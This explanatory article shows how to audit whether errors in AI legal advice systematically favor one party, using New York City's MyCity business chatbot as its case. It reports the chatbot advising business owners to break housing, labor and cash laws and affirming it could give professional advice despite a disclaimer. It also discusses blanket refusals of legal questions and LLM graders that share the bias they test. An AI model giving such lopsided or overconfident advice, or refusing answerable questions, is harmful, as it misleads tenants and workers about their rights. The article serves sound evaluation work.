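# How to detect whether errors in AI advice systematically favor one party

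## Random error, directional bias and the New York City business chatbot

People now ask AI systems about disputes between two parties, such as a worker and an employer who disagree about overtime, or a tenant and a landlord who disagree about a deposit. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually gives one party more than the law does and the other less. Over many questions, the errors may hurt both parties about equally, or they may favor one of them. Finding out which requires a planned test, or audit, because even a lopsided list of mistakes does not settle the question. A chatbot that New York City ran for business owners from 2023 to 2026 illustrates the difficulty.

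### The MyCity chatbot

The city announced the chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, its online portal for public services. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and used a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including advice on how to comply with regulations and avoid fines.

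Five months later, reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, asked the chatbot questions that a landlord or shop owner might ask. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, first published in March 2024 and reposted in 2026, lists the answers. The chatbot answered that landlords did not have to accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal form of rent assistance. The city forbids landlords to reject tenants over their source of income, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The chatbot also answered that restaurants could refuse cash, despite a 2020 city law against it, and that employers could take workers' tips and change their schedules without any rules on notice. Rosalind Black, the housing director of Legal Services NYC, tested the chatbot herself and was told that a landlord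 could lock out a tenant and charge any rent.

Other journalists soon added to the list. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported answers that let an employer fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and let a restaurant serve cheese that a rat had bitten. Reuters' *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (2024) noted that the chatbot still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, when it had risen to $16. A test for the magazine Entrepreneur by Shibu, in *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong*, turned up a wrong answer on whether shops must post prices that include the credit card surcharge. (They must.)

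Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" and kept it online. The city added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. Reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. The city later improved some of the answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" at a press conference that Vice dates to January 28, 2026. By February 4 the city had taken it down, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

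### What the reported errors prove

All of these errors favored the business, in the sense that each answer allowed it to do something the law forbids. An owner who acted on one could still be fined or sued, which worried the head of the city's restaurant association. The errors are weaker evidence that the chatbot leaned toward business than they appear to be.

Journalists published a couple of dozen wrong answers at most, while users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 alone. Nobody published a count of how often the chatbot overstated what the law requires of businesses. Such errors would be unlikely to make news, since a shop that accepts cash it could have refused has broken no law. The reporters were also looking for advice to break the law, and some of their questions could only be answered wrongly in a business's favor. For example, landlords must accept vouchers,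 so the only possible mistake is to say they can refuse them. The published answers therefore cannot show how often the chatbot erred against businesses, or whether it was asked many questions where it could have.

Errors in the other direction occur elsewhere. Offenhartz mentions that Air Canada had to refund a customer after its chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy. The chatbot had described a more generous policy than the real one, so the error favored the customer over the company that ran the chatbot.

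The errors may also reflect a tendency to favor whoever is asking. The city built the chatbot for business owners, so such a tendency would have produced much the same list of errors. One exchange is weak evidence against this explanation. A tenant attorney asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs, and the chatbot answered with an unqualified no, which The Markup presented as another of its failures. That error also favored the landlord, even though the question came from the tenant's side. But it is only one answer, and when reporters entered the same question twice more, they got two quite different replies.

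The minimum wage error may not have come from bias toward employers. The chatbot gave the old figure after the wage had gone up. Since minimum wages seldom fall, an out-of-date figure will nearly always favor the employer. A run of errors in one direction is a good reason to test a system properly, and the evidence in the MyCity case shows little more than such a run.

### Two scales

Both terms here assume equal chances to err in either party's favor. Random error is no more likely to favor one party than the other. Directional bias is a tendency to err in one party's favor more often or by a larger amount. Neither term implies intent.

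If two shop scales are each wrong by 100 grams every time, but one reads heavy or light at random and the other always reads heavy, an inspector who records only the size of each error will rate them the same. If both weigh cheese at $10 a kilogram, each error moves $1 between shop and customer. After 1,000 sales, the scale that always reads heavy has moved $1,000 from the customers to the shop. On the random scale, the overcharges and undercharges mostly offset each other, and there is about a 95% chance that the net transfer is less than about $62 in either direction.

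*N* errors of size *s*, each in a random direction, typically leave a net transfer of around *s*√*N*, while *N* errors in the same direction add up to *sN*. The gap widens as *N* grows. If a shop's scale is off by $1 on each of a million sales, the net transfer will typically be about $1,000 if the errors are random and $1,000,000 if they all favor the same side. Errors accumulate in the same way when a chatbot answers many people.

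The picture understates one harm of random error. Someone who buys cheese every week will come out roughly even, but most people don't face eviction often enough for the errors to even out. A tenant who moves out because of a wrong answer gets nothing back when another wrong answer leads a different tenant to stay longer than the law allows. The errors cancel only in the overall transfer between tenants and landlords as groups, and even there only partly. Directional bias harms individuals in the same way, and it also steadily moves money or rights from one group to the other.

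Errors can favor one party without changing an accuracy score. Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 questions about employment law, half of which the law decides for the worker and half for the employer. Each gets 100 wrong. The first chatbot's errors split evenly between the parties, and the second's all favor employers. Both score 90 percent. New York's own figures had this limitation. The city's technology office claimed an accuracy above 95 percent for the MyCity chatbot. According to the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the office had used the wrong denominator, and the rate for August 2025 was between 84.8 and 92.7 percent. Changing the denominator was a useful correction, but it could not show which party the wrong answers favored, and the auditors did not sort them that way.

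How much a one-sided error matters also depends on who the opponent is and whether anyone checks the answer. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, collected 153 first-person accounts of using AI on a real legal matter, posted to six Reddit forums between January 2023 and January 2026. In 68 of them (44.4 percent), an individual faced a company or other institution, and in another 16 the opponent was the state. Without the 20 accounts that had no adversary or came from professionals, the share facing a company or other institution is just over half. Housing came up in 22.2 percent of all 153 accounts and employment in 15.0 percent.

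Only 17.3 percent of the accounts reported checking the AI's output independently, for instance against a legal source or with a professional or a second model. In about a fifth of the discussions, the user asked other Reddit users to judge it. Some people will have checked without mentioning it, and people who post about their disputes surely differ from people who don't, so these figures aren't estimates for AI users in general. But they suggest that it is fairly common for a tenant to read that the landlord is right and have no easy way to find out otherwise. If she then pays or moves out, the error may never be noticed.

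### Why one question gets different answers

A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different occasions, which complicates an audit. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Above zero, as *LLMbench* (2026) explains, it samples from the probabilities, so it picks a token with a 30 percent probability about three times in ten. If it picks "yes" when "no" was the most likely token, the rest of the answer will usually be consistent with "yes".

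Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate the variation for models that run on a company's servers. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), the answers of a Claude model fixed at temperature zero matched across repeated runs no more often than those of nine models with no temperature control. One possible reason is that servers add long series of numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes which token is chosen.

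A model's answers to the same hard legal question can vary widely between runs. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 disputes from US appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, and asked three models 20 times per dispute which party should win, with temperature set to zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on different runs for 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4 percent. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the models had weighed the arguments.

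Those models date from 2024, and judges had split on the questions they were given. Some newer models are much more consistent, at least on other tasks. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave almost identical answers to survey questions across ten runs, with agreement coefficients of 0.97 or higher, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.60 on one question.

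A model that answers consistently can still err in one direction, though, like a scale that always reads 100 grams heavy. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that models' accuracy barely changed over five runs of a project management exam, and warned that a consistent model may still be "systematically wrong".

Repeating a question can show whether the chatbot's answers to it lean toward one party. When a reporter at The Markup asked the voucher question, the chatbot correctly said that landlords have to accept vouchers. Ten colleagues then asked the same question, and all got the wrong answer. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely, ten wrong answers in a row would happen about once in 1,000 tries, so the chatbot's answers to this question almost certainly leaned toward landlords. Establishing directional bias would still require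 results from many questions.

### Paired tests, disparate treatment and disparate impact

Paired testing, which is used to enforce US housing and lending law, can detect directional bias without collecting errors. Investigators make two inquiries that differ in only one feature and compare the results. In housing, a Black and a white tester with matching incomes might ask the same agent about the same apartment. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests for AI in Korean court work, already applies this logic to legal AI. It changes a trait such as gender or nationality, holds all other facts constant, and counts a resulting change in the model's judgment as bias. In a wage dispute, the test could vary whether the worker or the employer is asking.

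Chatbot prompts that are alike in everything but the party are hard to write, because even small changes in wording can affect the answer. New York's auditors found that typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the MyCity chatbot's response, and that a question about summer camps for a five-year-old got a detailed answer or none depending on word order. If two prompts differ in both phrasing and party, a tester can't tell which difference changed the answer. Answers also vary by chance, so a difference within a single pair is weak evidence of bias.

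Paired prompts can also detect leanings that are not errors. *BiasLab* (2026) used opposed framings of workplace questions and found that models consistently leaned to one side on subjects such as remote work and the structure of the work week. This finding makes a similar lean on workplace law plausible but doesn't show one, because the question of whether remote work is a good idea has no correct answer against which to measure errors.

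These methods use two terms from US discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, as when a landlord turns away applicants because they are Black. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one protected group more than another without sufficient justification. A landlord who turns away everyone with a housing voucher applies the same rule to everyone, but where most voucher holders are Black, the rule will exclude far more Black applicants than white ones.

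Being a tenant or an employee is not ordinarily a protected trait, so a chatbot can favor landlords over tenants without either kind of discrimination, and an audit mainly borrows this field's ways of measuring. But MyCity's reply about vouchers, which favored landlords over tenants, could also have caused a racial disparity if enough landlords had followed it, because the city's voucher holders are disproportionately Black.

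## Scoring an answer: whether it is wrong, whom the error favors and by how much

The accuracy figures for the MyCity chatbot measured only whether its answers were right. To detect directional bias, an auditor must also record which party each error favored and how much it could harm the other party. The auditor needs a defined set of questions, correct answers that experts wrote before the test, and coding rules that nobody changes after seeing the results.

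### The questions and the answer key

An error rate is hard to interpret unless the auditor can describe the questions used to measure it. They might be the questions that tenants sent to a legal aid hotline last year, or one question for every duty in a state's wage statute. Real questions reflect what people want to know, but they often lack a fact that decides the answer. Questions written from statutes can include the necessary facts, but they give an obscure rule as much weight as one that applies every payday. Court cases supply detailed facts and a ruling, but they cover only disputes that somebody thought worth taking to court.

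*Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases its 12 tasks on 3,165 statutory provisions, past law exams and recent court judgments from Jiangsu province. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) uses 65 US court cases about giving legal help without a license. The researchers rewrote each case as a first-person account followed by three requests for help. They also changed the names, dates and sums of money, because some chatbots had recognized the cases in pilot runs.

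Each question should name a place. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), which covered seven models and two languages, found that models otherwise tend to assume a place from the language of the question. A chatbot might then give the correct rule for the wrong country, and the coder would have to guess whether that was an error. Naming the place can also change how willing a model is to answer. In Escher and colleagues' tests, 21 of 23 models gave legal advice more often when the user mentioned a location, with a median increase of 4.4 percentage points across all 23.

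The auditor also has to judge answers as of a fixed date, because a correct answer can go out of date, as MyCity's minimum wage figure did. Liang, Lu and colleagues studied AI answers about residential leases in New South Wales, Australia, in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (November 2026). They fixed their legal sources, prompts and scoring procedure before looking at the final test questions.

For open-ended questions, the answer key should list every point that a good answer needs, including amounts, deadlines, remedies and any missing fact the chatbot should ask for, so that coders can check for omissions. The key must also specify which facts it assumes, since the parties to a dispute rarely agree on them. In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 25 legal experts separated what the client believed from what the court accepted in each of 461 Chinese and US cases. A simulated client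 told the model the client's version, and graders scored the model's advice against the court's version.

Experts make mistakes too, and their mistakes can be mostly in one direction. Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) collected 200 job interview questions for *HireWatch*, labeled 50 of them unlawful under US federal law, and had nine attorneys check the labels. The attorneys agreed with 97.7 percent of the "lawful" labels but only 86.7 percent of the "unlawful" ones. In an audit with an answer key like this, doubtful labels would account for more of the apparent errors in the employer's favor than of those against the employer, so the model would look more biased toward employers than it is. Keeping only the questions on which every expert agrees would fix this, but it would leave only 32 of the 50 unlawful questions, each checked by three attorneys.

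### Coding the direction of an error

Each answer gets one of four codes: correct, wrong in party A's favor, wrong in party B's favor, or wrong without favoring either. The coder chooses a code by comparing what each party would get under the answer with what they would get under the law. An answer can favor a party even if that party could be sued for acting on it, as with MyCity's errors.

For a yes-or-no question, the answer key determines in advance which party a wrong answer would favor. A wrong answer favors the employer on a worker-right question, where the law supports the worker, and favors the worker on an employer-right question. An audit needs both kinds of question, in known proportions. Amounts and deadlines can be wrong in either direction, so the coder has to compare them with the key to see which party the error favors.

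Suppose a warehouse worker earns $20 an hour. She works 50 hours a week and her employer pays her for 40. She asks a chatbot whether her employer owes her anything, given that she agreed to the hours, and what she can do about it. The key for this example simplifies the US Fair Labor Standards Act:

- Hours above 40 a week earn one and a half times the normal rate, and a worker can't sign this right away.
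- She can claim unpaid overtime from the two years before she sues, or three if the employer broke the law willfully.
- The court normally doubles the award.
- The employer may not punish her for complaining.

Her employer therefore owes her 10 × $30 = $300 a week, which comes to $31,200 over two years and $62,400 when doubled. The table shows how a coder would treat seven possible answers.

| Content of the answer | Code | Effect if she relies on it |
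|---|---|---|
| She agreed to the hours, so her employer owes nothing | Wrong, favors employer (false statement) | She loses the whole claim |
| Complete except for the two-year limit | Wrong, favors employer (omitted deadline) | After two years in the job, each week of waiting costs her $300 before doubling |
| Complete except for the doubling | Wrong, favors employer (omitted remedy) | She may settle for half |
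| Complete, but repeatedly warns that complaining ruins careers and suggests letting it go | Correct in substance; tone favors employer | She may never claim |
| "I can't give legal advice. Please consult an attorney." | Refusal | She is no better informed than before |
| Her employer owes double pay, or $400 a week | Wrong, favors worker | She asks for $100 a week too much |
| Complete, but cites the wrong section of the statute | Wrong, favors neither | Probably none |

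A real answer may contain several of these faults, some favoring opposite parties, so the auditor can split the answer into claims and record each fault separately. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate legal AI, propose scoring a claim only if changing whether it is true would plausibly change what the user does. They then check whether each of these claims has "legal warrant", meaning that its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's situation, is current and has the legal force that the answer attributes to it.

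In Taranukhin and Shwartz's main example, someone has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A chatbot could answer yes and cite a real rule, but that rule covers cases between private parties. When a federal agency is a party, the deadline is 60 days. The researchers don't code whom such errors favor, but this one would favor the agency. A person who reads the answer on day 40 will probably give up an appeal that was still possible, while someone who reads it on day 5 will only file sooner than necessary. The harm therefore depends on when the person reads the answer.

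Existing scoring methods often lose the direction of an error even when the raw answers show it. In one task, Lan and colleagues asked 26 AI systems to name the kinds of compensation at issue in a labor case. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. In their worked example, the answer key had one kind of compensation and the model listed three, including the correct one, for a score of 0.5. A model that listed only one of three correct kinds and nothing else would also score 0.5. If a worker had asked what to claim, the first model would have told her to claim too much and the second too little.

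### Omissions, tone and refusals

Three of the answers in the table make no false statements about the law but still favor the employer. An audit that checked only for false statements would pass all three.

The lease study shows how much an accuracy score can miss. Liang and colleagues wrote 2,000 questions about tenancy and kept 300 for the final test. They ran five versions of a system on the same language model, each with more checks than the last. Two legal experts scored every test answer for accuracy and for serious failures, which included wrong legal information, unsupported deadlines or amounts, dangerous omissions, and answering when it should have asked for a missing fact.

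Accuracy rose only from 82.3 percent in the simplest version to 84.0 percent in the most heavily checked, while serious failures fell from 20.7 to 5.7 percent and the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 58.7 to 82.3 percent. At least 71 of the simplest version's 300 answers therefore reached the right outcome but failed some other requirement. Two of the versions in between had the same accuracy, 83.7 percent, but serious failure rates of 11.7 and 8.0 percent.

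The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small and already dated, so these rates don't carry over to current chatbots. Liang and colleagues also didn't record whether the failures favored landlords or tenants.

In medicine, where researchers have scored omissions for longer, the worst errors tend to be omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) found potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model, and most of these errors were omissions. Attorneys who reviewed conversations for Escher and colleagues complained of similar omissions. For example, chatbots advising people injured in car accidents did not ask about neurological injuries, which people with broken bones often don't think to mention. Leaving such an injury out of a claim favors the other driver's insurer.

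Every answer leaves something out, so coders need a rule about which omissions count. The simplest is to count only omissions of points in the key and to check each point separately. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of medical advice, shows why an overall impression isn't enough. Its grader marked each critical action as a hit, partial or miss, and also labeled the reason for any gap. It labeled 329 responses as having no gap, but had marked at least one action as a miss in 98 of them.

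Omissions can favor one party even when a chatbot leaves things out without regard to who benefits. In a wage dispute, most deadlines apply to the worker, because the worker is making the claim, so a chatbot that often omits deadlines will favor employers. The key should also include points that protect the employer, such as defenses against the claim, so that an omission can hurt either side. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 advised a client in a dispute over performance pay. Its answer covered 95 percent of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but it favored the client by accepting their theory of underpayment without first establishing whether any contract or policy promised the bonus.

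Tone is harder to code. One method can be adapted from *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026), which studies chatbots that comfort people without helping them. Raters mentally delete every purely supportive sentence and judge whether the rest is still a complete reply. A coder in a bias audit could delete the warnings and encouragement, score what remains against the key, and then rate separately whether the deleted sentences push the reader toward making a claim or giving up. Some warnings are justified. Employers sometimes retaliate illegally, and a chatbot helps the worker if it mentions the risk, explains that retaliation is unlawful and suggests keeping records. The experts should decide which warnings are accurate when they write the key.

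Researchers disagree about how to score refusals. Nghiem and colleagues asked models to choose interview questions and counted a refusal as choosing no unlawful ones, which is a perfect score. Lan and colleagues give no credit when they can't extract an answer. Liang and colleagues accept a refusal if the question called for one. Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their scheme on 18 answers they wrote themselves, three for each of six questions. They failed all six blanket refusals because the chatbot could have given some useful and correct information each time.

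A refusal can do harm even though it contains no false statement. *First, do NOHARM* also estimated what would happen if the patient got no advice, and found potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than for any model it tested. In the overtime dispute, a refusal leaves the money with the employer, whether the worker or the employer asked. An auditor should therefore give refusals their own code and compare how often workers and employers get them.

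Advice to see a lawyer also needs a separate code, since a chatbot can answer a question and still give that advice. Escher and colleagues found a referral in 81.0 percent of responses, but in 61.5 percent when they counted only clear recommendations, not suggestions to "consider" a lawyer.

### Contested law

Some legal questions have no settled answer. Courts may have disagreed about what a statute means, or the facts may support either conclusion, as they often do when a driver claims to be an employee and the company calls him a contractor. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used appeals in which a judge dissented, which come close to this kind of question.

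On contested questions, such as those about remote work in *BiasLab*, an audit can measure a preference but not an error. A model that sides with employers on 80 of 100 contested questions has a clear preference for them. But the better arguments may favor employers on more than half of the questions, so an even split isn't necessarily neutral. These results belong in a separate table from the errors.

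When a legal question is open, a chatbot can still err by presenting it as settled. Taranukhin and Shwartz include "unsettled" among their labels for how well a source supports a claim. They would credit a model for pointing out the conflict and penalize it for turning a contested argument into settled advice. This error favors the party whose argument the chatbot presents as law.

Before anyone tests the model, the experts should decide which questions are contested. If they decide afterward, an auditor who dislikes a result could change it by reclassifying a few questions.

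### Weighting errors by consequence

Suppose a chatbot makes 20 errors about overtime, ten favoring workers and ten favoring employers. Each error favoring workers overstates one week's overtime by $100, which the employer can correct on the next payday. Each error favoring employers leads a worker to miss the deadline for a $5,000 claim. If everyone acts on the answers, workers gain at most $1,000 while employers gain $50,000, and the workers can't get their money back.

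So the coder should record the amount at stake, any right that the reader could lose, and whether the reader could undo the mistake later. Not every loss has a price, so auditors often use tiers. Taranukhin and Shwartz put background statements in the low tier, claims that may affect planning in the medium tier, and deadlines, eligibility, loss of housing and immigration status in the high tier. Their weighted error rate is

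weighted error rate = (total weight of the faulty claims) ÷ (total weight of all the claims that matter)

where a faulty claim is one that its source doesn't support, or that is too broad or doesn't apply. To measure direction, an auditor would calculate this separately for the errors that favor each party.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If the three tiers have weights of 1, 2 and 3, the overtime errors above come to 10 points in the workers' favor and 30 in the employers' favor, a ratio of 3 to 1, compared with 50 to 1 in dollars. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend choosing weights in advance and reporting how the results change under different ones. The unweighted counts should also appear, for readers who reject the weights.

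Coders also need to know whether they are rating how bad a consequence would be or how likely it is. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a study of AI advice to caregivers, has coders rate only how severe the harm would be if it occurred. They choose the most serious consequence with a clear basis in the case, without assuming extra facts. Rating severity alone suits legal advice, because an auditor can usually work out what a reader would lose by missing a deadline but has little idea how many readers would miss it.

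### Agreement between coders

At least two people should code each answer independently, without knowing which model produced it. In a bias audit, they should also not know which party asked, if possible. An answer such as "your boss owes you $300" reveals who asked, but an assistant can rewrite it in the third person first. Alternatively, coders can record only what the answer contains, such as "gives a deadline of one year", and a fixed rule can determine which party that favors, so that the coders' sympathies can affect the result less.

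The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned codes at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

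Suppose two coders sort the same 100 wrong answers, and each decides that 80 favor the employer and 20 favor the worker. They agree on 80 answers, but chance alone would produce agreement on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Of the 20 answers that each coder thinks favor the worker, only 10 are the same.

The two experts in the lease study reached a kappa of 0.78, averaged over several kinds of label. An average can hide poor agreement on the hardest judgments, so a bias audit should report kappa for the direction code separately. Even a high kappa doesn't rule out a bias that both coders share. Two lawyers who have only represented employers may agree about nearly everything, so it would be safer to pair one of them with a lawyer who represents workers.

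### Language models as graders

Large audits usually need a language model to do most of the grading. Escher and colleagues had 26,910 responses and estimated that labeling them by hand would take almost 31 weeks of full-time work. On a test sample, their grader reached kappas of 0.62 and 0.59 with the two human coders, who reached 0.78 with each other. Zhang and colleagues got higher agreement with a panel of three models, none of which graded models from its own company. The panel agreed with legal experts on 95.5 percent of 422 items, with a kappa of 0.848. The higher agreement may partly be because the panel checked specific points that experts had written for each case, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

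The main danger in a bias audit is that the grader shares the bias being tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a grader may miss the same errors as the model it grades if both come from the same model family. If both wrongly treat an agreement to work long hours as giving up overtime pay, the grader will mark that answer correct. The audit will then miss errors that favor the employer while still counting those that favor the worker.

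Graders from other companies may not solve the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared several language models with two cheaper graders on sets of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. In the cases where one of the cheaper graders, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) similarly concludes that adding graders and reporting how well they agree does not remove a bias they share.

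Giving the grader the answer key and asking narrow questions, such as whether the answer mentions the two-year limit, makes the grades depend less on how the grader interprets the law. People should still check a sample of the grades, separately for errors that favor each party. If a model makes 50 errors in each party's favor, and the grader catches 45 of those that favor workers but only 35 of those that favor employers, the audit will report a bias toward workers that doesn't exist. The sample needs to include answers the grader marked correct, because the errors it missed are among them.

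## Comparing error rates instead of counting errors

After the coders finish, the auditor knows how many errors favored each party. Comparing the two totals directly can suggest a bias that doesn't exist or hide one that does, because the totals depend partly on how many questions of each kind the audit included.

### Unequal chances to err

An audit might ask Chatbot A 200 questions about employment law, 150 where the correct answer favors the worker and 50 where it favors the employer. If Chatbot A gets 10 percent of each kind wrong, it makes 15 errors that favor employers and 5 that favor workers. It makes three times as many errors against workers because it had three times as many chances to, so the counts alone don't show bias. Some of the reporters' questions to the MyCity chatbot could not have produced an error against business.

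An unbalanced set of questions can also hide a real bias. Chatbot B gets 20 percent of worker-right questions wrong but only 5 percent of employer-right ones. In an audit with 40 worker-right and 160 employer-right questions, it makes eight errors in each direction and looks even-handed. With 20 worker-right and 180 employer-right questions, it makes four errors that favor employers and nine that favor workers, so it appears to favor workers even though its error rates favor employers.

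Such imbalances arise easily. Most duties in a wage statute fall on employers, for example, so an auditor who writes one question for each duty will mostly write questions on which the worker is right.

### Dividing errors by the chances to make them

The remedy is to divide the errors in each direction by the number of questions on which the model could have made them. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, call this measure DirErr, for directional error. For any possible answer *y*,

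DirErr(*y*) = (questions on which the model wrongly answers *y*) ÷ (all questions to which *y* is the wrong answer)

DirErr runs from 0, when the model never makes a given error, to 1, when it makes the error at every opportunity. For Chatbot A, DirErr is 15/150 for "the employer is right" and 5/50 for "the worker is right", or 10 percent for both. For Chatbot B, it is 20 percent for "the employer is right" and 5 percent for "the worker is right", whatever the mix of questions.

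Shafiei and colleagues developed the measure for arithmetic. They wrote 300 scenarios in which two people spend time, money or some other quantity, and asked six models whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. The correct answer was "more" in 87 scenarios, "less" in 119 and "equal" in 94. The models therefore had 213 chances to answer "more" wrongly but 181 to answer "less" wrongly, so a raw count of errors would have exaggerated any tendency toward "more".

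With neutral wording, most models still erred most often toward "more", at rates from 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93 percent for the small Qwen2.5-3B. Across 14 versions of each prompt, including a word such as "more" or "equal" usually made models err toward that word. Models rarely gave "equal" as a wrong answer under neutral wording, but one did so at a rate of 94 percent when the prompt used the word. Most rates fell below 30 percent when the models reasoned step by step in free text. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably make few errors on these sums, so the measure is more useful to an auditor than the rates.

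Some models in the experiment did the arithmetic correctly but described the result from the first person's side. They answered that she spent less when the expected label was that the other person spent more, and the scoring counted this as an error toward "less". A coder in a legal audit can make the same scoring mistake by looking for a particular word.

An auditor who uses DirErr on legal advice has to decide which questions go into each denominator. A yes-or-no question goes into only one denominator. A question about an amount goes into both, unless the correct amount is zero, because the model can only overstate it. The auditor also has to decide whether to count refusals. If a chatbot refuses 40 of 100 worker-right questions and gets 12 of the other 60 wrong, it has given wrong answers to 12 percent of the questions, but 20 percent of the answers it gave are wrong. An audit should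 report both figures and the refusal rate.

A user might instead want to know how often the chatbot is wrong when it tells her that her employer is right. In the first example, Chatbot A gives that answer 60 times and is wrong 15 times, or 25 percent. When it answers that the worker is right, it is wrong 5 times in 140, or 3.6 percent. The user has good reason to distrust the first answer more, even though the chatbot has no directional bias. The difference comes entirely from the mix of questions, in which the worker is right three times as often as the employer.

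Figures like these in some published results allow a rough check of which party the errors favor. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) covers predictions of whether claimants, who are normally workers, would win cases in the UK Employment Tribunal. For wins, both the models and the human experts had higher recall (the share of actual wins that they predicted) than precision (the share of predicted wins that came true). The two fractions have the same numerator, so both groups predicted more wins than there were. They also predicted fewer losses than there were, so their errors leaned toward the worker. This is a reason not to assume that AI errs toward employers, although predicting a judgment is a different task from explaining the law, and some claimants won only in part.

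Like a single accuracy score, overall error rates for two groups may not show which group the errors favor. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes a system for predicting reoffending that had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants, but whose errors more often penalized Black defendants and benefited white ones.

### Separating ability from reluctance

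Chatbot B's error rates differ by 15 percentage points, but the rates don't directly show whether it is worse than Chatbot A at telling who is right or only more willing to side with the employer. Signal detection theory measures these two things separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of jury trials, in which different instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they distinguished guilty defendants from innocent ones.

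The theory treats each question as giving the model some amount of evidence that the worker is right. Worker-right questions give more evidence on average than employer-right ones, but the amounts overlap. The model answers "the worker is right" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. A higher criterion produces more errors on worker-right questions and fewer on employer-right ones, even though the model is no worse at telling them apart. The theory can usefully describe a language model's answers even if the model contains no quantity corresponding to this evidence.

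With "the worker is right" as the signal, the calculation needs two rates:

- The hit rate *H* is the share of worker-right questions on which the model finds for the worker.
- The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of employer-right questions on which it also finds for the worker.

The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. Then

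*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *d*′ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of question apart, and is 0 if the model is guessing. The criterion *c* is 0 when the model favors neither answer, positive when it favors the employer, and negative when it favors the worker. Choosing "the employer is right" as the signal would reverse the sign of *c* and leave *d*′ unchanged.

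For Chatbot B, *H* is 0.80 and *F* is 0.05, so *d*′ = 0.842 − (−1.645) ≈ 2.49 and *c* = −½ (0.842 − 1.645) ≈ 0.40. The table compares Chatbot B with Chatbot A and a weaker model, Chatbot C.

| | Errors on worker-right questions | Errors on employer-right questions | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 10% | 10% | 1.282 | −1.282 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Chatbot B | 20% | 5% | 0.842 | −1.645 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
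| Chatbot C | 25% | 25% | 0.674 | −0.674 | 1.35 | 0 |

Chatbot B is almost as able as Chatbot A. With a neutral criterion, it would get about 10.7 percent of each kind wrong. Chatbot C makes more errors against workers than Chatbot B does because it is much less able, not because it leans toward employers.

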